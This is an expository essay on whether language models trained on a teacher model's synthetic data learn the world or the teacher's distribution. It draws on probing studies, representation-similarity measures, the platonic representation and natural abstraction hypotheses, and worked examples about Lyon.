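# Models trained on synthetic data: convergence toward the world or toward the data generator

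## Training on another model's output: the basic ideas

In machine learning, synthetic data are training examples that a program generated, rather than text, images or measurements that people collected. For language models, the program is usually another language model, called the teacher. The model trained on its examples is the student, and a large collection of them is a synthetic corpus. Developers use synthetic data because high-quality human text is running short, and because a teacher can produce large amounts of material that is rare on the web, such as mathematical solutions with all the reasoning written out. This raises the question of what the student learns, since much of its information about the world comes through a teacher.

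### From a city to a student model

Lyon lies at about 45.8 degrees north and 4.8 degrees east, whether or not anyone writes about it. Texts about Lyon contain information about its position even when they give no coordinates, because writers mention Lyon together with Grenoble or Geneva more often than with Gdańsk. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) attributes the map-like representations inside language models to the fact that how often two place names occur together depends mostly on the distance between the places. The proof covers word-embedding models, which give each word one fixed list of numbers, and its predictions also held in a range of larger models.

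A teacher that trains on those texts therefore acquires some internal record of where Lyon is. The teacher then generates its own corpus, say travel guides, encyclopedia entries and quiz questions, and a student trains only on that corpus. The fact has passed from the city to the student through human texts, the teacher and the synthetic corpus.

The student may come to represent the city or the teacher's account of the city. As long as the teacher is right, both possibilities lead to the same predictions. The predictions differ if the teacher has, for instance, mixed up Lyon with one of the American towns called Lyons, because the corpus then repeats the mistake and the student has no other source to correct it. They also differ where the teacher's text has habits unrelated to any city.

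Offenhuber (2025) argues in *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth* that synthetic data imitate observations but refer only to the model that generated them, not to anything in the world. This description fits computer-rendered faces, one of Offenhuber's examples, better than it fits a teacher model's text about Lyon. The teacher's text depends on what people wrote about Lyon, so it keeps an indirect connection to the city, and experiments can measure how much of that connection survives.

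The answer bears on two hypotheses about why separately trained models come to resemble each other. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, holds that the world itself favours certain high-level concepts, so many kinds of learner, including people, end up using the same ones. Both hypotheses attribute agreement between models to the world they all learn from. Two student models might instead agree because they learned from the same teacher model.

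### Looking inside a model

A representation is the list of numbers with which a model internally encodes an input. Llama-2, a family of language models that Meta released in 2023, encodes each token (a word or piece of a word) at each layer as a list of 4,096 to 8,192 numbers, depending on the model's size. Nobody assigned those numbers a meaning, so researchers need tools to interpret them.

The simplest tool is the linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers whose weights the researcher fits to some quantity that is already known. Imagine a model that encodes each city in just two numbers, a and b, and suppose that 10a − 3b + 40 comes out near the true latitude for every city. Latitude is then linearly readable from the model, and that formula is the probe. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, did this with Llama-2. They ran the names of 39,585 places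 through the model, collected the activity in a table A with one row per place, put the true latitudes and longitudes in a table Y, and looked for the weights W that minimise

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to memorise its examples, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers then scored the probe on places it had not seen. The score, R², is the share of the variation in the target that the predictions account for. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. R² was 0.88 for the smallest Llama-2 model and 0.91 for the largest, but only 0.22 and 0.36 for places inside New York City.

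Researchers disagree about how much such a score proves. Gurnee and Tegmark themselves noted that a model might encode only which country each place is in. The probe would then learn where each country lies from its own training examples, so the map would come from the probe rather than the model. When they left whole countries out of the probe's training data, it put the missing places in roughly the right relative positions but not the right absolute ones. They took this as weak evidence that the model has spatial features.

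Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, reran the analysis on static word vectors, which record which words tend to appear near each other in text and involve no further processing of the name. These already gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59, and vectors for each place's correctly identified Wikipedia article gave 0.79. A predictor given only each place's country reached 0.96. After Barenholtz removed differences between countries, the correlation between true latitudes and those decoded from the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 fell to 0.35.

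Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, used an even cruder method, predicting the coordinates from counts of two- to four-character sequences in the names. This reached 0.61. Garg treats that figure as a floor and calculates how much of the distance from there to a ceiling of 1 a probe covers. The largest Llama-2 covers (0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or about 77 percent, so it holds a good deal of information about location beyond what the spelling provides. For New York City the floor is 0.33, and the published probes do not clearly beat it.

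A good probe score on a student would therefore show that Lyon's position can be decoded from the student. It would not show whether the student has learned anything beyond the word associations in its teacher's prose. It could show whether the student's position for Lyon matches the real one or the teacher's only where the two differ. They may differ often, since half of the places Barenholtz decoded from the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 were more than about 760 km from their true positions, though some of that error comes from the probe.

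A model may also hold information that it never uses, so researchers test for use by changing the model's internal activity and checking whether its output changes. Gurnee and Tegmark fixed the activity of a single neuron at various values and saw the model's prediction of the decade of a song, film or book change with it. Such a neuron may be part of a circuit, a set of connected components that together carry out a particular computation. In 2023, Hanna and colleagues described a circuit in the older model GPT-2 that computes "greater than" for years. A circuit is a piece of the model's internal algorithm, the sequence of computations that leads from input to output. Two student models could both encode Lyon's position but use different algorithms to find its distance from Geneva, one calculating it from coordinates and the other retrieving a stored figure.

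Researchers compare two models' representations by looking at the relations between inputs, because the seventeenth number in one model's representation does not correspond to the seventeenth in another's. Huh and colleagues use nearest-neighbour overlap, which is the share of an input's nearest neighbours that are the same in both models, averaged over all inputs. Say the two cities closest to Lyon are Grenoble and Geneva in the teacher's representation, and Grenoble and Marseille in the student's. One of the two neighbours matches, so Lyon scores 0.5, and the overlap is the average score over all cities.

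Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, uses all pairs of inputs at once. For each model the researcher subtracts the average representation from every city's representation and then fills in a table, the kernel. The entry for two cities is their inner product: multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results. With K and L as the tables of the two models,

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

where ⟨K, L⟩ is the inner product of the tables themselves and ‖K‖ is the square root of ⟨K, K⟩. The score runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the teacher encodes Lisbon, Lyon and Warsaw in a single number each: −1, 0 and 1. A student with 2, 0 and −2 scores 1, since CKA ignores scale and mirror images. A student with −1, 1 and 0, which has Lyon and Warsaw the wrong way round, scores 0.25.

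The measures can disagree. If a student places every city among its correct neighbours but swaps Europe and South America, the overlap stays high while CKA falls. Neither measure shows why a student and its teacher agree. The student may score high because both match the map, or because it has copied everything from the teacher, including its errors.

Human legibility, another separate property, is how far people can state what a model represents and computes, using concepts they have or can learn. It does not follow from the model's writing being readable. A student model may write clear paragraphs about Lyon even if nobody can explain how it does so. Conversely, Othello-GPT, a network trained on move lists from the board game Othello, outputs only moves, but researchers can read the board position from its internal activity. They first had to find the right concepts. In Garg's comparison,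 a linear probe for black, white and empty squares is 74 percent accurate, below the 80 percent that comes from knowing only which player placed each disc. A linear probe for "mine", "theirs" and "empty" reaches 99 percent.

### Imitated text and checked solutions

In the simplest setup, a teacher model writes text and a student model learns to predict it token by token, as it would human text. This is a form of distillation, which means training a student to match a teacher's output. The student can learn from the teacher's probabilities for each next token or, as here, only from text sampled from them. If the teacher's text contains an error about Lyon, the student is trained to predict that error as if it were correct.

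In *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that the gains from teacher-written data soon level off near the teacher's own performance. They tried a generator with no outside teacher. They paired similar documents in a human corpus, trained a model to write the second of each pair from the first, and had it write new documents from seed documents drawn at random from the same corpus. In their smallest setting, a 3-billion-parameter student trained on these documents and the originals got 42 percent of the improvement in question answering that 20 times as much human text would have brought. The generator had no information about the world beyond that corpus, so a student can improve by training on synthetic text that contains no new information. Better test scores alone are therefore poor evidence that synthetic data has given a student new information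 about the world.

The other arrangement puts a verifier between the generator and the student. The verifier accepts or rejects each output, using, for example, an answer key, a test suite for code or a proof checker. Suppose a model writes eight solutions to 17 × 24, and three end in the correct answer, 408. In rejection sampling, the developer discards the other five and trains a model to imitate the three. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the student makes the attempts itself and receives a reward for each one the verifier accepts. The student is then updated to make successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely, and it tries again.

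A verifier checks the generator's output against something the generator does not control. For example, the product of 17 and 24 is 408 whatever the generator produces. An atlas could be used in the same way to check Lyon's coordinates. No comparable procedure exists for a travel essay, which is why verifiers mostly check mathematics and code.

However, the subject matter alone does not determine which arrangement is in use. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence describes pretraining on synthetic reasoning for 250 million mathematical problems and 259 million programming tasks, without checking the solutions against answers or running the code. The team argues that a solution with a wrong result still contains thousands of sound tokens, that discarding it would reduce diversity, and that the few wrong tokens are ordinary noise. This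 argument holds for random errors, but the student will learn a mistake that the teacher makes every time.

### Synthetic data in current training

Developers that publish their training recipes now report using trillions of synthetic tokens. In December 2025, NVIDIA reported in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) that it had made 2.1 trillion new tokens by rephrasing web pages with a model from Alibaba's Qwen family. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), published in February, describes a model trained on 17 trillion tokens. The data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for that model, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web text. In November 2026, the K2 Team reported about 10 trillion synthetic tokens, and four of its six models share a pretraining corpus of 22 trillion tokens. Rephrasing is the mildest form of training on another model's output, because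 each synthetic document is based on a human one.

DeepSeek has been more cautious. It filtered auto-generated and templated pages out of the web data for *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), whose corpus has more than 32 trillion tokens. The aim was to reduce the risk of model collapse, the deterioration that can occur when models train on model output. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026), it was still removing text from less capable models, which it treated as a hidden form of duplication, but it was also exploring methods for large-scale synthetic data in future.

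Most pipelines start from human text and mix imitation with checking. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) shows the usual order. The model first trained on 20 trillion tokens, with filtered and synthetic web text as the largest component, and then on a curated set of demonstrations. Next, it went through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on many kinds of task. The last stage was distillation, in which more than ten specialised teachers gave token-by-token guidance on text the model had written. Even the fully synthetic corpus in *It's All Training* (2026) started from 50,000 Wikipedia articles.

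A model trained on a mix of human and synthetic text learns about Lyon from several sources at once: human-written pages, rephrased pages, exercises written by a teacher model, and perhaps a few checked answers. If the finished model represents Lyon's location correctly, researchers cannot tell from that alone which sources it learned this from. Identifying them requires experiments in which the researcher controls all of the student model's training data.

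## The platonic representation argument when the data come from a model

Huh and colleagues support the platonic representation hypothesis with a mathematical argument about an idealised world. Most of the argument still holds if a teacher model replaces that world as the source of data, but the conclusion is then about the teacher.

### From events to a shared kernel

In the idealised world, a sequence of events Z follows an unknown probability distribution. Models receive only observations of these events, such as photographs or sentences. Huh and colleagues assume that each kind of observation is a one-to-one function of the event, so any photograph or sentence identifies its event exactly.

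The argument concerns contrastive learners, which train on pairs of observations. In genuine pairs, the two observations occurred close together in time. In the rest, they come from random moments. The learner assigns each observation a list of numbers and uses the inner product of two lists to judge whether a pair is genuine. If a share s of the training pairs are genuine, the best possible score for observations a and b is the log odds:

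log [ s P(a, b) / ((1 − s) P(a) P(b)) ] = PMI(a, b) + log [ s / (1 − s) ]

The pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a and b is log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))], where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together and P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities. PMI is positive when a and b occur together more often than chance, zero when they are unrelated, and negative when they occur together less often than chance. With enough data, a contrastive learner ends up with a kernel (its table of inner products) that equals the PMI table plus a constant. This requires a condition on the distribution, roughly that it is smooth enough for inner products to reproduce the table exactly.

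One-to-one observations leave probabilities unchanged, so two photographs, or two sentences, have the same PMI as the two events they represent. An image model and a text model therefore arrive at the same kernel, which is determined by the events. As a check, Huh and colleagues counted how often pairs of colours occur within four pixels of each other in a set of small photographs. The PMI calculated from those counts arranged the colours roughly as human perception does and as language models arrange colour words.

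Real networks are not ideal learners, and many different representations can fit the same data. Huh and colleagues name three pressures that narrow the choice:

- Many tasks: fewer representations are good enough for a thousand tasks than for ten, so more data and more varied objectives leave fewer solutions.
- Capacity: if a best representation exists, a larger network is more likely to be able to express it.
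- Simplicity bias: deep networks tend toward simple fits, and Huh and colleagues suggest that the tendency grows with size.

### A teacher in the world's place

If every training pair comes from a teacher's corpus, and Q is the teacher's distribution over text, the best score becomes log [Q(a, b) / (Q(a) Q(b))] plus a constant. The algebra is unchanged because no step requires P to describe anything physical. Two ideal students of one teacher will therefore share a kernel, the PMI of the teacher's distribution. A technical exception arises when developers cut off the least likely tokens as they sample from a model, as many do. This gives some pairs a probability of zero and a PMI of minus infinity, which no finite inner product can match.

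The step from observations back to events fails. A teacher's sentence about Lyon is not a one-to-one function of anything in Lyon, since the teacher samples at random, leaves things out and makes mistakes. Huh and colleagues concede that their proof strictly holds only for one-to-one observations. For other cases, they suggest that two models can align only as far as their inputs share information. The limit for a student follows from the data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory. The teacher's corpus cannot contain more information about the world than the data the teacher learned from, unless something else, such as a verifier, adds some.

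Huh and colleagues used model-written text to test the effect of information content. They had an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model summarise detailed image descriptions at several lengths, and found that language models' representations of the longer summaries agreed better with vision models' representations of the images. They used the summaries to compare models, not to train them. Huh and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment that is closer to the student's situation. Sharma and colleagues had language models write drawing code, then trained vision models only on the rendered pictures. The vision models learned decent visual representations, so a generator that has learned only from text can pass on a good deal of visual structure.

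How much the failed step weakens the hypothesis depends on what "reality" means. In a footnote, Huh and colleagues allow that an event may be only an index for observations, and that the joint distribution of these indices could itself be the platonic reality. Under that definition, the hypothesis applies unchanged to data from a teacher model, with the teacher's distribution as the reality. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, describe a similarly modest version, in which models converge on the structure that generates their observations. They object to the stronger claim that models recover reality itself, because similarity between models does not establish what either model represents. For example, two models can share an internal state that accompanies every mention of Lyon, whether that state represents the city or the word. If the models learned from a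 teacher, the state could also represent the teacher's habits of writing about Lyon.

The three pressures also act on a student, but push it toward Q. More examples from the teacher rule out representations that fail to predict the teacher's text, including some that would describe the world better. A larger student can reproduce Q more closely, including its errors. Simplicity bias favours the simplest description of the teacher's text, which need not be a law of nature. Huh and colleagues expect larger models to hallucinate less, but only if the training data are "sufficiently lossless and diverse". A corpus that contains the teacher's mistakes does not meet that condition.

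A proof for a simpler kind of network casts doubt on whether these pressures produce agreement. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, study networks whose trainable layers are a chain of matrices. Only the product of the matrices affects the output, so multiplying one layer by an invertible matrix and the next by its inverse changes the representation in between but not the predictions. Almost all perfect solutions therefore have representations that do not match. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, still finds matching ones because its random steps act like a penalty on the average squared size of the gradient, and only matching solutions minimise that penalty.

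In this model both networks learn the same target, a fixed linear map of the input plus random noise. The map could come from a teacher or from the world, and the networks would agree equally well. But their agreement depends on the noise. Without it, every perfect solution has zero gradient on every example, so the penalty no longer favours one over another. A teacher that always gives its most likely answer comes close to this noiseless case. Students of such a teacher could match its answers perfectly and still differ internally, at least in networks this simple.

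### A worked example

In an invented example, each passage in a human corpus names one city, Lyon or Gdańsk, and one body of water, the Rhône or the Baltic. The correct pairs, Lyon with the Rhône and Gdańsk with the Baltic, each appear in 0.4 of the passages, and the two mismatched pairs each appear in 0.1. Every name appears in half the passages, so a city and a body of water would occur together with probability 0.25 if they were unrelated. The PMI of a correct pair is therefore log (0.4 / 0.25) = log 1.6, or 0.47 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and that of a mismatched pair is log (0.1 / 0.25) = log 0.4, or −0.92 nats.

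A teacher learns these frequencies perfectly and then writes a corpus at temperature 0.5. Temperature is a sampling setting, and values below 1 make likely outputs more likely. At 0.5, the sampler squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. The probability of each correct pair rises to 0.16 / 0.34 = 0.47, and that of each mismatched pair falls to 0.03. Their PMIs become 0.63 and −2.14.

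| Corpus | Each correct pair | Each mismatched pair | PMI, correct | PMI, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.47 | −0.92 |
| Accurate teacher, temperature 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.63 | −2.14 |
| Confused teacher, temperature 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.22 | 0.18 |
| Confused teacher, temperature 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.35 | −0.49 | 0.33 |
| Half human text, half confused teacher at 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.10 | −0.11 |

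The accurate teacher's data exaggerate the differences between PMIs, but the Rhône is still Lyon's nearest neighbour. The lower temperature has only doubled every PMI and subtracted 0.31, and neither change affects CKA.

The confused teacher mixes up the two cities and, more often than not, places Lyon on the Baltic. Its students all place Lyon next to the Baltic and Gdańsk next to the Rhône, so they agree with one another as closely as the accurate teacher's students do. The lower temperature strengthens the false association just as it strengthened the true one. A milder confusion would have weakened the correct association without reversing it, because in this small example the false association becomes the stronger one only when false pairs outnumber true ones.

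With more than two options, sampling at a low temperature can change which neighbours a student learns, even if the teacher's knowledge is perfect. Suppose passages about the Rhône name Lyon 40 percent of the time, and Geneva and Avignon 30 percent each, while passages about the Saône name Lyon 45 percent of the time and Mâcon 55 percent. Lyon is then closer to the Saône than to the Rhône. At temperature 0.5, Lyon's share rises to 47 percent in Rhône passages, where it is the most likely city, and falls to 40 percent in Saône passages, where Mâcon is more likely, so Lyon becomes closer to the Rhône.

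### Several teachers and mixed corpora

A student that trains on several sources learns the PMI of the combined corpus. In the example, human text must make up more than 25 percent of the corpus to move Lyon back beside the Rhône in the student's representation if the confused teacher generates text at temperature 1, and more than 39 percent at temperature 0.5. Text from accurate teachers could also correct the error, but only if the teachers' mistakes differ. Teachers that learned from the same web pages may well share a mistake, in which case adding more of them would not make the corpus more accurate.

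Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, provide a controlled case of two sources that partly agree. They generated sentences in two artificial languages from branching grammars four levels deep. The languages shared the rules of the upper levels but had different rules and symbols at the lower levels. They trained small transformers to predict the next symbol. Separate models, each trained on one language, still gave a sentence and its translation similar neighbours in their middle layers, and the similarity was stronger when the grammars shared more levels.

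Two teachers with the same knowledge but different writing styles resemble two such languages, so by analogy their students should converge on the shared knowledge while keeping the styles apart. But these grammars are random and describe nothing outside themselves, so the models converged on a common generator rather than on a world. On this account, teachers would pass on a shared error as readily as a shared truth.

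Doshi and colleagues also distinguish having the same neighbours from having the same coordinates. When one model learned both languages, it encoded shared content along the same directions only if the training data included enough sentences that switched language partway through. This suggests that it matters how developers combine human and synthetic text. If the two never appear in the same document, a student could store the same fact along different directions for each kind of text, and a probe fitted on human text might then fail on text from the teacher.

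Rare subjects are a weak point for any mixture. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, found that language models and text-embedding models agree more about frequent English words than about rare ones. The disagreement fits an error inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency. If generated text mentions a subject a quarter as often as human text did, that error doubles, and students may disagree about the subject even if everything the teacher wrote about it was correct.

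### How much models actually converge

This argument assumes that models converge. Huh and colleagues found that more capable language models agree better with vision models, but the highest nearest-neighbour overlap was only 0.16. They used ten neighbours among 1,024 image–caption pairs, so chance would give about 0.01. Even at 0.16, the two models disagree on more than eight of every ten neighbours. The trend was very weak with CKA. They separately compared 78 vision models, including some trained on synthetic images, but grouped them by performance and not by data source.

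*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) attributes part of the apparent agreement between models to how researchers measured it. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) gives even unrelated representations a positive score when they have many dimensions relative to the number of inputs, so wider models look more alike. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 32-layer models give 1,024 comparisons, any of which could score high by chance, and deeper models give more.

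To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of images and captions many times, recomputed the best match each time, and took a high percentile of the resulting scores as the new zero. This calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

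*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this conclusion is too narrow. The paper compares the minimum spanning trees of two representations, the shortest networks of links that connect all the inputs. After calibration, agreement on the links also grew with model capability, which the paper takes as a sign of convergence beyond local neighbourhoods. Agreement was much weaker when the lengths of the links had to match too.

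In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues disputed both conclusions in *From Plato to Aristotle*. In the vision and language models they studied, about 88 percent of the shared tree links joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so the trees mostly repeat the neighbourhood result. The chance level of CKA depends on how many dimensions a layer effectively uses. When that level rises faster with model size than the score does, calibrating the best match can erase or reverse a real trend. In the first generation of Llama models, the correlation between CKA and model size went from 0.68 to −0.85 after calibration. In the Pythia family, where the raw score rose faster than the chance level, the correlation changed only from 0.93 to 0.89. With layers fixed in advance and the original preprocessing, calibrated CKA kept the sign of its trend in all four families. Shi and colleagues conclude that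 global convergence remains an open question.

Their experiments also weaken the case for neighbourhood agreement. In the BLOOMZ family, at middle depth, the correlation between this agreement and model size was 0.84 with the original preprocessing and −0.92 when extreme values were not clipped. The overlap score also depends on the number of inputs. With ten neighbours, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 among 256 images to 0.0085 among 16,384. The overlap expected by chance fell faster, so the score relative to chance was higher for the larger set. The models therefore do agree on neighbours, but a single overlap score means little unless the number of inputs and the preprocessing are also reported.

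Students of a single teacher would not necessarily learn the same distances either. Shi and colleagues proved that, in an idealised setting, two contrastive learners with different objectives rank all distances in the same order but assign them different values. Image networks trained with the same two objectives matched less closely than the theory predicts, and even with 500,000 training images, neighbours differed between every pair of networks. The shared kernel in the PMI derivation is therefore a poor guide to how closely two real networks will match, even when their data come from one source.

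Models with similar representations may also use them differently. Usama and Chang compared 16 language models on 800 reasoning problems in *Convergence Without Understanding* (May 2026). They split each model at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. The models were also more alike on problems that most of them failed (0.897) than on those that most solved (0.830), the opposite of what one would expect if success came from a shared picture of reality. Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed must work similarly.

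They did not calibrate CKA as Gröger and colleagues did, and some of their groups contained only about 200 problems, few enough for width to inflate the scores. That makes the absolute values unreliable, but it does not easily explain the drop from 0.875 to 0.274, because both figures come from the same models and problems. It is less certain that the drop reflects different reasoning, since layers that prepare different output words can differ for that reason alone.

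Their most awkward result for the platonic hypothesis is that untrained networks with random weights were more alike than trained ones, with a CKA of 0.864 against 0.612. Nearest-neighbour overlap was also higher for the untrained networks. Architecture alone can evidently produce a lot of similarity. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports higher CKA among three models of the usual text-generating design than between any of them and a model that reads text in both directions, although nearest-neighbour overlap did not separate the two groups. High similarity between two students of one teacher therefore can't be attributed to the teacher without at least two comparisons: with untrained networks of the same design, and with students of the same design that learned from a different teacher.

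## The natural abstraction argument when the data come from a model

The natural abstraction hypothesis also attributes agreement between learners to the world, but it starts from how physical systems lose information. To predict what the far end of a gearbox will do, an engineer needs the rotation angle of each gear but can ignore the positions of its atoms, because noise in between wipes out almost all other information about the gear.

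In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: learners with a wide variety of architectures end up using approximately the same summaries.

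The patterns shared across documents in a synthetic corpus come from what the teacher model has learned and how it tends to generate text, so a compact summary of those patterns matches human concepts only if the teacher's concepts do.

### The natural latents theorem

The most developed result on convergence comes from Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*. It concerns two idealised agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same two observables, X₁ and X₂. These could be two photographs or two documents. Each agent explains the observables with a latent, a variable that the agent does not observe directly. The theorem has two premises:

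- Agreement on observables: both models give the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
- Mediation: within each model, X₁ and X₂ are independent of each other for anyone who knows the latent.

The two latents may otherwise have nothing in common, just as two scientific theories with different internal structures can make identical predictions. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent translates into Bob's terms, meaning that the value of his latent always determines the value of hers, whichever latent he has chosen. She has this guarantee exactly when her latent also satisfies redundancy, which means that each observable alone determines its value. In symbols, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent.

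Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Let X₁ and X₂ be the exact states of the molecules in two well-separated parts of the container. Temperature is redundant because either X₁ or X₂ alone is enough to work it out. It also mediates, because someone who knows the temperature learns nothing more about either state from the other. Temperature combined with the position of one molecule in the first part would still mediate, but it would not be redundant, since X₂ does not reveal where that molecule is.

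The core of the proof is that a mediator determines every redundant variable. If Bob's latent is a mediator, then X₁ and X₂ are independent given any value of it. So are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂), since each depends on only one of the two variables. But both equal Alice's latent, so Alice's latent is independent of itself given that value, which is possible only if it is constant. Each value of Bob's latent therefore determines a single value of Alice's.

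For the converse, Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, because once X₁ is known, X₂ adds no information about it. Alice's guarantee has to cover this choice, so X₁ alone must determine her latent. The same argument with X₂ completes the redundancy condition.

The theorem allows for real cases, which satisfy its conditions only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of Carol, who flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The second batch leaves her with 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority. Their earlier work used latents that stay partly random even for someone who has seen the data, which gave weaker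 guarantees. In the post introducing *Natural Latents*, they report a proof that wherever such a latent exists, one fully determined by the data also exists.

### Agreement about the teacher's text

Wentworth and Lorell do not discuss synthetic data, but their theorem applies to it if the observables are documents that a teacher wrote. Two students of one teacher easily meet the first premise because, with enough data, they learn the same distribution of text, much as ideal students in the PMI argument learn the same kernel. If each student's latents also mediate between documents, any natural latent that one student uses can be expressed in terms of the other's latents. This mediation condition is harder to check because a neural network's latent variables are not explicit.

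A person's expectations about documents on Lyon come from the city and from what people have written about it, while a student model's come from its teacher. The two assign the same probabilities only where the teacher is accurate or where the person happens to share its mistake.

The theorem requires this match to be exact, but a lemma in the paper's appendix allows an approximate one. If X₁ and X₂ are independent given a latent under one distribution, they are nearly independent given that latent under any second distribution that the first approximates well. The measure of approximation is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite if the first distribution gives zero probability to something that has positive probability under the second. The lemma therefore does not apply if a teacher never writes the correct date of an event but the person expects to see it.

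The person can restore agreement by modelling the teacher rather than the world. Someone who knows which mistakes a teacher makes can predict its text as well as the student can, and the student's natural latents then translate into that person's terms, including its false beliefs. So a student trained on wrong data can still be understood in principle. But the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists. People still have to find it, and they may search for it in the wrong place if they don't know where the data came from.

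### A false date in every document

Suppose a bridge in Lyon opened in 1889, but a teacher model has learned that it opened in 1898. The teacher writes thousands of documents about the city that all give the date as 1898 but otherwise vary at random.

The observer in the example must start out uncertain, because a quantity with only one possible value is only trivially a natural latent. Suppose the observer thinks 1889 and 1898 are equally likely to be the real date, and that the teacher has an 80 percent chance of being right.

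The teacher's belief is then a natural latent of the corpus. Any single document reveals it, and an observer who knows it learns nothing about one document by reading another. The real date meets neither condition. A document that gives 1898 leaves a 20 percent chance that the bridge opened in 1889, or 0.72 bits of uncertainty. An observer who knows the real date still gains 0.72 bits of information about a second document by reading the first, because both repeat the teacher's belief.

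If the observables are instead records from outside the corpus, such as the inscription on the bridge and the city's construction accounts, the real date is a natural latent because both records give it. The teacher's belief is no longer one, because neither record contains any trace of it.

A document paired with the inscription has no exact natural latent for the date. Wentworth and Lorell show that a natural latent exists only if the two observables are independent given some quantity that can be determined from either one alone. Here the document gives the teacher's date and the inscription gives the real one, and these are related but not identical. If the teacher were wrong only 1 percent of the time, a document would leave 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the real date, and the two dates would be nearly interchangeable. But that figure is an average over many dates, so it doesn't help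 with the particular date that the teacher has wrong.

Randomness in the teacher's output does not change the argument much. Suppose the teacher writes 1898 in 70 percent of documents and 1889 in the rest, so that no single document shows which date it writes more often. In a similar example, Wentworth and Lorell split a thousand rolls of a biased die into two halves. Each half gives nearly the same estimate of the bias, which makes the bias an approximate natural latent between them. Two halves of the corpus likewise give nearly the same estimate of how often the teacher writes 1898. The same is true of any other regularity in the teacher's text, including traits that people cannot see there.

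### Several teachers

Now suppose that 30 teachers write about the bridge, each with an independent 20 percent chance of wrongly believing the date is 1898. If we split them into two groups of 15 and treat each group's documents as one observable, the majority date within a group is wrong only 0.4 percent of the time, so we can infer the real date from either group almost with certainty. Because the groups are also independent given the real date, the real date is now an approximate natural latent of the corpus.

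As with the PMI kernel, extra teachers help only if their mistakes differ. If half of each teacher's 20 percent error rate comes from a common source, such as a shared web page, a majority vote is wrong about 10 percent of the time however many teachers there are. The natural latent between the groups is then the date stated on that page.

Even if the teachers' errors are independent, a student may not adopt the date most teachers give. If each teacher has a recognisable style, the student predicts the text better by learning which teacher gives which date. The real date can then be recovered from what the student has learned, but the student will still write the wrong date, 1898, when a prompt resembles text from a teacher that gives it.

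### How often models share errors

Measurements suggest that language models' errors are closer to having a common source than to being independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares multiple-choice answers from hundreds of models on two leaderboards. On the leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent expected at random. Models with the same developer or architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after controlling for developer and architecture. One model from Google and one from Writer, another company, gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that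 both got wrong, though the two models have no publicly stated connection.

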